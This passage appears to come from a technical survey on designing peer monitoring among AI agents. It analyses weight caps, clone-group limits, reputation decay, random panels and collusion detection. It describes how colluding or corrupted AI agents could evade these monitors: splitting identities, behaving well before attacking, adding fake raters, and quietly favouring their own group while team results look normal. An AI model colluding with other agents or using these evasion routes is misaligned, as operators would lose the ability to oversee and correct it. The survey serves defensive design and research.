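A cap is an upper limit on the weight one agent may have. In the earlier example of one expert monitor (weight 2.20) and four weaker ones (0.41 each), the expert decided every case alone. Under a cap of 1.2, it needs at least one of the others to agree with it.

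| Largest weight allowed | Accuracy with an honest expert | Accuracy if the expert always votes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No cap | 90% | 0% |
| 1.2 | 89% | 13% |
| 0.41 (equal votes) | 79% | 48% |

The cap of 1.2 lowers accuracy by only one percentage point, because the four weaker monitors are seldom all wrong at once. It gives the group only a little protection against a hostile expert, because all four must be right to outvote it.

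A cap on each identity's weight rewards owners for splitting their deposits among more identities. Suppose a system gives one unit of weight for every $100 deposited. Without a cap, an owner with $1,000 gets ten units however many identities they use. If the system caps each identity at two units, the owner gets only two units with one identity but still gets all ten by splitting the money equally among five.

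Softer limits have the same flaw. If weight grows with the square root of the deposit, four identities that each deposit a quarter of the money have twice the combined weight of one that deposits it all. The log-odds weights also reward splitting. A monitor with 80 confirmed reports and eight rejected has a weight of 2.20, but four identities with 20 confirmed and two rejected each would have a combined weight of 7.8. Individual caps are therefore useful mainly where each identity is tied to a verified owner.

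### Caps on clone groups

The obvious repair is to make identities that belong together share one allowance. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MiniRep*, do this for clone groups, in a system that combines several agents' answers to the same question. If a group has $m$ members, a combined weight of $M$ and a largest single weight of $p$, the system limits its total to

$$\min\left\{M,\; p\,\bigl[1+0.15(\sqrt{m}-1)\bigr]\right\}$$

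and scales down every member's weight in proportion. Three equal clones count as 1.11 agents and ten count as 1.32.

Three monitors whose errors have a correlation of 0.85 are worth 1.11 independent ones, according to the formula for shared errors in the section on concentration. But Zhang and colleagues set the 0.15 by hand rather than deriving it from measured errors. The allowance also keeps growing with the group. Ten thousand clones would count as 16 agents, although at a correlation of 0.85 they could never be worth more than 1.2 independent ones.

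The cap works only if the system knows which agents are clones. Zhang and colleagues assume that a registry such as ERC-8004 can supply this information, but most identities there don't list a service, and a dishonest owner could register its clones as different models.

The cap also reduces the influence of honest agents. Unrelated owners who use the same popular model must share one allowance, even if their agents looked at different evidence. In the DeepMind swarm, all 100 agents ran on one model. If each had started with a weight of 1, the formula would have given the whole swarm a total weight of 2.35 and the 24 whistleblowers a combined weight of 0.56. In a system that acts at a total weight of 1, all 24 together could not have triggered action under the cap, although any one of them could have without it.

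### How MiniRep performed under attack

MiniRep also checks each answer before combining it with the others. A language model with 1.5 billion parameters estimates whether the answer is correct, and a separate score measures how well it agrees with the other answers, counting each clone group as one source. A small neural network looks for signs of manipulation, such as a false claim that the other agents agree. From these checks, the system derives a quality score $q$ and a risk score $r$, then adjusts the agent's historical weight:

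$$w = w_{\text{hist}}\; e^{\,3(q-q_{\text{med}})-8r}\; m$$

$q_{\text{med}}$ is the median quality of the current answers, and $m$ is a further penalty for blocked answers and recent suspicion. For a blocked answer, $r$ is at least 0.9 and $m$ at most 0.01, so the penalties alone cut the weight to less than 0.00001 of its historical value. An agent can't get a blocked answer accepted, however good its record. MiniRep then selects seven of ten agents, trying to include at least three clone groups and no more than three agents from any one group.

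Zhang and colleagues corrupted three of the ten agents in their experiments. They tested four mixes of strong and weak models, four choices of which agents to corrupt, and seven attacks, for 112 conditions per dataset. In some attacks, the corrupted agents agreed on a wrong answer. In others, they behaved well for 30 tasks before attacking, or changed one arithmetic operation in an honest answer. The datasets were GoEmotions (labelling emotions in text), MATH (competition mathematics) and HumanEval Pro (programming), with 100 tasks from each. The table compares MiniRep with the best of seven rivals, which included equal voting, Beta reputation and EigenTrust. All figures are percentages.

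| Test | Best rival, no attack | MiniRep, no attack | Best rival, attacked | MiniRep, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoEmotions, exact match | 21.50 | 21.75 | 19.59 | 21.16 |
| GoEmotions, partial credit | 36.42 | 34.42 | 34.87 | 33.94 |
| MATH | 59.25 | 66.75 | 54.37 | 61.95 |
| HumanEval Pro | 79.50 | 77.75 | 77.92 | 78.15 |

The only large gain is on MATH, where MiniRep beat every rival in 84 of the 112 conditions. It won all 28 conditions with seven strong agents and three weak ones. When all the models were weak, it averaged slightly less than Beta reputation (35.7% against 36.0%).

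Most of that gain seems to come from MiniRep being better at picking correct answers, rather than from resisting attacks. On MATH, it led Beta reputation by 11.5 points without attacks and by 7.6 points under attack. The attacks lowered MiniRep's score by 4.8 points and Beta reputation's by only 0.9. MiniRep had an advantage in picking answers because it could use the checking model's assessment of the current answers before combining them, whereas its rivals received that assessment only afterwards, to update reputations.

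Zhang and colleagues did not test the clone-group cap by itself. Their additional experiments vary the attacks and the mix of models but always run the complete system, so the cap's contribution is unknown. Choosing seven of the ten agents at random and counting them equally scored 43.5% on MATH under attack, about the same as counting all ten equally.

MiniRep's detector was weak. On MATH, it flagged about 35% of the manipulated answers and 9% of the other answers. If all three corrupted agents attack at once, about two in five flags will fall on honest agents, and each of those flagged agents then loses 98% of its weight for at least the next three tasks. The system can flag at most 30% of agents at a time, which matches the true share of attackers in the experiments, but a real operator wouldn't know that share.

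The results also come from stored answers that each method combined without debate among the agents. Zhang and colleagues report no significance tests, and the 112 conditions reuse the same 100 tasks, so the lead of 0.23 points on HumanEval Pro is not evidence of a real advantage. The gain on MATH is more convincing because it also appeared with two attacks that the checking models had not seen in training.

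### Decay of old reputation

Decay limits how far a long record can raise an agent's weight. With the decay factor of 0.9 used earlier, a monitor's log-odds weight cannot exceed $\log 11$, or 2.40. Without decay, a monitor with 1,000 confirmed reports would have a weight of 6.91. A newcomer whose first ten reports are all confirmed reaches 2.02 under decay, so monitors that arrived early can't build an insurmountable lead.

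The drawback is that the system treats 1,000 good reports as hardly better evidence than ten. Decay also does little to limit a group that stays active, since its members can remain near the ceiling by filing easy, true reports.

MiniRep tracks an agent's recent quality with a score that moves 30% of the way towards a worse result but only 8% of the way towards a better one. An agent at 0.80 that gives one worthless answer drops to 0.56, and it needs nine answers of its usual quality to recover half the loss. This rule penalises betrayal heavily, but it penalises honest mistakes just as much.

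### The influence limiter

Paul Resnick and Rahul Sami proposed the influence limiter in 2007 for recommender systems, where attackers use fake accounts to promote products. Each account starts with a small reputation, and any harm it does lowers that reputation by at least as much.

To apply it to peer monitoring, suppose the system currently puts the probability that agent B is guilty at $q_{\text{old}}$, and a monitor's report would change this to $q$. If the monitor's reputation is $R$, the system moves only a fraction $\beta = \min(1,R)$ of the way:

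$$q_{\text{new}} = (1-\beta)\,q_{\text{old}} + \beta\,q$$

Once the truth is known, the system sets $o$ to 1 if B was guilty and 0 if not, and updates the monitor's reputation:

$$R \leftarrow R + \beta\left[(o-q_{\text{old}})^2-(o-q)^2\right]$$

Suppose the estimate is 0.10, the report would raise it to 0.80, and the monitor's reputation is 0.05. The estimate rises only to 0.135. The monitor's reputation then grows to 0.089 if B was guilty or shrinks to 0.019 if B was innocent.

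Because squared error is convex, moving a fraction $\beta$ of the way increases the error by at most $\beta$ times the increase from moving all the way, and the monitor's reputation falls by exactly this maximum. By the same argument, a monitor never gains more reputation than the amount by which it reduced the error. Its net damage over all cases therefore cannot exceed its starting reputation, and the damage from $n$ identities cannot exceed $n$ times that amount.

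A designer who wants to limit 10,000 false identities to one unit of damage in total, equivalent to one completely wrong verdict, has to start every monitor's reputation at 0.0001. Honest newcomers then have almost no influence either. If every case looks like the example, each confirmed report multiplies a monitor's reputation by 1.77, so a newcomer needs 17 to reach full influence, compared with six if it had started at 0.05. The system discards most of the information in those early reports. Resnick and Sami proved in 2008 that any system that limits $n$ false identities to $c$ units of damage must discard an amount of information from each honest rater that grows at least as fast as $\log(n/c)$.

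The guarantee treats all cases as equally important, so a group could build its reputation on minor violations and then use it to sway the one verdict it cares about. The guarantee also requires that the truth eventually be revealed. If a captured verifier decides what counts as true, the limiter will reward that verifier's allies.

### Random panels and rotation

If the system draws verifiers at random for each case, a group can't choose which cases its members judge, and a briber doesn't know in advance whom to approach. Suppose 20 of 100 verifiers collude. The chance that they hold a majority on a random panel of five is

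$$\sum_{k=3}^{5}\frac{\binom{20}{k}\binom{80}{5-k}}{\binom{100}{5}} = 5.3\%$$

On a panel of fifteen, where they need eight seats, it is 0.18%.

These figures assume that every honest verifier votes correctly. If honest verifiers err one time in ten, colluders can win with fewer seats.

| Panel size | Colluders hold a majority | Colluders get the wrong verdict they want |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.3% | 13% |
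| 15 | 0.18% | 2.7% |

A panel of fifteen takes three times as much work as a panel of five, and it helps much less against a larger group of colluders. If 40 of the 100 verifiers collude, they hold a majority on 31% of panels of five and 19% of panels of fifteen. The calculation treats honest verifiers' errors as independent, so clones would do worse.

Colluders may get several attempts. If they can bring the same accusation 20 times before fresh panels of five, they have a 66% chance of getting a majority at least once. If they can influence the draw and discard up to nine panels, their chance of getting a majority is 42%. The system should refuse repeat accusations without new evidence and use a source of randomness that no verifier controls.

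Rotation gives each verifier a fixed term, so an attacker who captures one controls it only until the term ends. But if a fifth of the candidates belong to the attacker's group, a random replacement has a 20% chance of belonging to it. Short terms waste experience and leave less time for audits. In the earlier example, a verifier took about two months to judge 59 planted violations, so a two-month term would end just as the results came in. Short terms also weaken deterrence, because the verifier that risked losing $120 over a year would risk at most $30 over a three-month term.

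### Agreement across groups that usually disagree

X's Community Notes gives little credit for support that comes from only one side. Its published method predicts how rater $u$ will rate note $n$ as

$$\hat r_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n$$

where $\mu$ is the overall average and $i_u$ is how generous the rater is. The factors $f_u$ and $f_n$ place raters and notes on a scale that the system learns from who agrees with whom, and their product captures support that comes from sharing a viewpoint. What remains is $i_n$, the note's appeal to raters of any viewpoint. X shows a note as helpful only if $i_n$ is high enough.

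To see the effect, leave out $\mu$ and $i_u$ and suppose there are two sides, at $f_u=1$ and $f_u=-1$. If 90 raters on one side all find a note helpful and ten on the other all find it unhelpful, its plain average is 0.90 but its $i_n$ is only 0.50. A note that 70% of each side finds helpful has an $i_n$ of 0.70, so it ranks higher. Adding 900 more supporters to the first note's side would leave its $i_n$ at 0.50. (The real method also shrinks its estimates when there are few ratings.)

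An attacker can still gain influence by adding fake raters to the other side. If 30 fake raters first imitate the ten opponents on ordinary notes and then support the attacker's note, 75% of that side finds the note helpful, and the note's $i_n$ rises to 0.875.

In peer monitoring, the sides might be agents with different owners or models. Requiring agreement between them would protect innocent agents from a group of accusers on one side, but it would also let a group that controlled one side block every conviction of its members. Agreement between different models is also weaker evidence than it looks, because models share errors.

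### Can colluding groups be identified?

If an operator knew which agents were colluding, it could put them under a shared cap or keep them off the same panel. In *COLOSSEUM*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) looked for collusion in both what agents write and what they do. Their agents divided up work such as software tasks and were supposed to maximise the whole team's reward. The researchers gave two of the agents a private channel without suggesting that they collude.

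A judge model scored the conversations for collusion from 0 to 5. Nakamura and colleagues measured actions by regret, which is how much more reward an agent could have earned by choosing differently while the others' choices stayed fixed. A pair has an advantage if its members have less regret than the rest of the team.

Across 19 models, the private channel raised the judge's score by 0.51 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.35 to 0.71. The pair's advantage rose by 0.31, but the interval ran from −0.52 to 1.19, so there was no clear effect on actions. Agents often talk like colluders without acting like them, so a monitor that reads only messages would accuse many pairs that gained nothing. The private channel also gave the pair extra room to communicate, which may explain part of the change.

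The judge was only moderately reliable. On 36 transcripts, its scores had a rank correlation of 0.67 with the median human rating for whether collusion had occurred. On two narrower questions about manipulating other agents, the correlations were 0.37 and 0.42.

In hospital simulations, some agents received instructions to favour their own group while keeping the overall result unchanged. Groups that included the agent in charge of shared supplies usually gained an advantage while overall performance stayed about the same, so an operator watching only the team's results would have missed the collusion. Nakamura and colleagues report that auditing the private channel and verifying agents' claims both significantly reduced collusion.

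The method assumes that the auditor already knows who belongs to the group. Without that knowledge, an auditor of 100 agents would have to test 161,700 possible groups of three. At a false-alarm rate of 1% per group, the auditor would flag about 1,600 innocent groups.

A probe avoids this search by giving each agent its own score. It is a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations while the model writes. Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, tested several on simulated committees of three to eight agents, some of which had secret instructions to push the group towards the wrong option. Their system ranks the agents by score and compares the top one, the top two and so on with the rest. It therefore examines only $n-1$ possible groups for $n$ agents and doesn't need to know how many are colluding.

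Earlier studies had reported nearly perfect detection, but their colluders had all received an instruction to collude and their honest agents had not. Mohsin and Rahman added agents that received the instruction and refused. The probe from one earlier study scored 0.46 at distinguishing colluders from refusers, where 0.5 is guessing. Their reconstruction of another detector flagged 88% of colluders and 85% of refusers.

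A probe trained with agents that refused to collude as counterexamples caught 86% of collusion attempts before the vote, with false alarms in 1% of the other discussions. But when the researchers removed the instruction from the text the model was processing, the probe's score for separating colluders from refusers fell from 1.00 to 0.61, because it had mostly been detecting the instruction. Another probe, trained on agents that had all received the same prompt and chosen freely, scored 0.73 without the instruction but caught only 45% of attempts.

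If one discussion in 100 involves collusion, and a probe catches 45% of those discussions and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, about 31% of its alarms will be correct. An alarm could therefore justify a temporary shared cap or an audit, but not removal. Reading the conversation instead would not solve the problem, because in 57% of attempts no colluder argued publicly for the group's option before the vote. Probes also require access to a model's activations, which an operator usually lacks when the agents belong to other companies.

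### Rewards for leaving a colluding group

An operator can also encourage colluders to report each other. Competition authorities do this by offering immunity to the first cartel member to confess. Suppose each member of a colluding group gains 10 from a false verdict and has a 5% chance of being exposed. An exposed member loses the gain and incurs a penalty of 90, so staying silent is worth 5 on average. If the first member to bring proof gets immunity and a reward of 20, each member does better by reporting, and the fear that another will report first is a further reason to do so.

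The reward may also attract staged collusion. An owner could have one identity collude and another report it. The owner loses money if the first identity forfeits a deposit of 90, but earns 20 each time if that identity is disposable and has no deposit. Paying rewards only from collected penalties would remove the profit.

Such rewards can divide agents with separate interests, but they have little effect on a group with a single owner, because the owner would pay every other member's penalty.

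### Why no peer mechanism can resist every group

In many monitoring systems, agents compete for a position and also judge their competitors. Economists and computer scientists call these peer mechanisms. *Manipulation and Peer Mechanisms* (Olckers and Walsh, 2022) divides the defences against manipulation into audits, rewards for truthful reports, and *impartial* rules, under which a participant's report can't affect its own chance of winning.

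One way to make a rule impartial is to split the agents into two halves and let each half choose verifiers from the other. An agent then gains nothing for itself by slandering a rival in the other half, but it can still help an ally there, and the ally can help it in return. If 100 agents are split at random, two allies end up in different halves about half the time.

Olckers and Walsh note that participants in most models care only about their own chances, although favouritism is common in practice. In one study they cite, entrepreneurs competing for loans biased their reports in favour of friends and family.

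Extending impartiality to every possible pair of agents would make reports useless. Agent A's report could not affect the chances of B, C or anyone else, since A might be allied with any of them. It could not affect A's own chances either, so it would have no effect.

A designer has to decide which groups to guard against. If agents are split into two halves that judge each other, the designer can put agents with the same owner in the same half so that none of them judges another. Some models in the survey use a network of conflicts of interest to specify who may not report on whom. Hidden alliances remain possible, and every restriction leaves fewer agents eligible to judge each case.

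Letting the number of winners vary also helps. Olckers and Walsh report that an impartial rule that must always award a fixed number of prizes may have to choose someone nobody nominated. A system that appoints verifiers with an impartial rule should be able to leave a position empty.
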